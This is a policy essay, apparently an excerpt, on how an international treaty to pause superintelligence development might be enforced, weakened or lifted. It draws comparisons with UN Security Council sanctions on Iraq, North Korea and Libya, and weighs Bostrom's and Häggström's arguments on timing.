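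The draft treaty's clearest legal difference from the Council's measures is its withdrawal clause. A party could give notice and leave without anyone's vote, whereas no state can withdraw from a Council resolution. Galbraith compares triggers in Council resolutions to treaty exit clauses, since both reassure a government that it will not be trapped. The draft is designed to limit the benefit of leaving, because a country that had given up its chips could not then join the AI race. Neither leading state seems likely to surrender its chips, however. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons anyway.

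North Korea's case also shows that the Council can bind a state that has left a treaty. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, the Council ordered it to abandon its weapons, although it had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the Council backed an AI treaty with a binding resolution, a state could likewise leave the treaty and still be bound by the resolution. Under Article 103 of the Charter, obligations under the Charter prevail over those under other agreements. Unless the resolution had an end date, one permanent member could then keep the pause legally in force after the treaty had ended. A sentence in the resolution saying that it expires when the treaty does would prevent this.

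A pause can also weaken without anyone voting to lift it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that had once required 27 times as much computation. They propose banning the research behind these improvements, but they expect some progress to continue. Keeping the computation limit equally strict would then require lowering it, which either member of the Executive Council could veto. In an emergency, the technical body could lower the limit on its own, but only for thirty days.

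A government that wanted the pause to fail could also undermine the monitors. The Executive Council would need consensus to adopt a budget and to appoint a director-general every four years. China or the United States could withhold its consent, leaving the ban in place while the inspectorate ran out of money or had no director-general. The sanctions on North Korea and Iran outlasted their panels of experts in much the same way. Losing the monitors would do more harm to an AI pause, because each side's restraint depends on being able to check the other.

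### What would count as safe

Resolution 687 made sanctions relief for Iraq depend partly on its government's "policies and practices", which let any permanent member decide that Iraq had not done enough. A pause that lasted until superintelligence was "proven safe" would have the same weakness. No finite number of tests can show that a system will never do something catastrophic, so a government that preferred to keep the pause could always ask for more tests.

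The October 2025 statement requires less than proof, but its standard is no easier to apply. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more. If that share fell to 15 per cent, some governments would say there was a broad consensus that the technology was safe, and others would point out that about one researcher in seven still saw a serious risk of disaster.

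Public support is easier to measure, since pollsters can ask about it. A comment under plex's post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a poll in which 64 per cent felt that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe. But the statement does not specify how much support is required, or whether the American and Chinese publics must both approve. The Chinese government could also influence the result through its control over what citizens read about AI, and American companies could do so by spending heavily on advertising.

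The list of conditions could grow, as it did for Iraq. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders may also want to see progress on unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability before lifting the ban. No government is likely to solve all of these problems, so anyone who wanted the pause to continue for other reasons could always cite one of them. Britain and the United States similarly insisted that Iraq comply with every relevant resolution before it could export oil.

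A precise test would be harder to manipulate but might measure the wrong thing. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but they chose to limit the computation that goes into them because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. A test for lifting the pause would face the same problem. Companies could train their models to pass a published set of safety tests, and governments would then learn little about the danger from the results, however clear.

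A trigger like the Yugoslav one, which required a report but not a favourable one, would make no sense for AI, because the purpose of a pause is to find out whether it is safe to continue. Someone has to judge the evidence, and it matters a great deal who does. The vague test in Iraq's case did so much harm because any one of five governments could decide that Iraq had failed it. If lifting an AI pause required twelve of fifteen governments to agree that the evidence was good enough, they could agree for different reasons, and no single government could keep changing the standard.

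### Restarting too early or never

The case for making a pause hard to lift is that restarting too early might cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that people could probably survive misuse of AI or the economic damage it does, but not a superintelligence with the wrong aims. They think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so governments should prepare for a long one. Lifland also thinks many years of slowdown are necessary.

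The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he complains that Amodei would only slow the car a little when the driver needs to stop. The comparison shows why someone might want to stop without knowing how far away the edge is. It also implies that driving can resume when the fog clears, but the passengers may disagree about whether the fog has cleared.

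The best-known case on the other side is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Everyone now alive will die without great advances in medicine, so waiting is dangerous for them too. In Bostrom's models, which count only the interests of existing people, going ahead is often the better choice even when the chance of catastrophe is high. Under many assumptions, the best plan in these models is to move quickly to AI with general human-level ability and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

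Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. According to Mindplex's summary, *Bostrom on AI development*, one way this could happen is that the pause becomes permanent and the benefits of superintelligence are lost. Amodei shares some of this concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

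Häggström calls the position in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" under present circumstances. Another objection is that the paper's conclusion depends on leaving out future generations, which Bostrom does deliberately. In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, he counted them and reached almost the opposite result. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom's earlier argument therefore gives readers who care about people not yet born a strong reason to accept a long pause.

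Governments that keep an AI pause too long can still end it later, although people whom better medicine might have saved will have died in the meantime. If they lift it too early and the worst happens, nobody can correct the mistake. This difference supports a higher bar for lifting an AI pause than for lifting a trade embargo.

That doesn't mean one state should be able to keep the pause in force alone. Someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously might prefer a single veto, since one government that saw the danger clearly could then protect everyone else. But the same five states would hold the veto whatever their reasons for using it, and some of them have used it in the past for money or to keep an enemy weak. If lifting the pause required twelve of the Council's fifteen votes, any four governments could still keep it in place, and it should be possible to find four if the danger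 were serious and the evidence reasonably clear.

A pause that is too hard to end can also become unsafe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to compare the risk of ending the agreement with the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence despite it. If that happened, the countries obeying the pause would fall behind. African states stopped observing the flight ban on Libya when they lost patience with it, which did little harm. But governments that lost patience with an AI pause would have good reason to hide their work and might take fewer precautions than they would in the open.

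Raising the training limit slightly should require less agreement than ending the whole ban. In the draft treaty, the United States and China can each block either one. A slight rise carries less risk, and it would let researchers test their safety methods on somewhat stronger systems before anyone built much stronger ones. Negotiators could let a technical body approve such rises unless several governments objected, and require twelve votes or more to remove the limit altogether. This would give people who fear a permanent pause a way to loosen it that no single state could block, while a full restart would still need most governments to agree.
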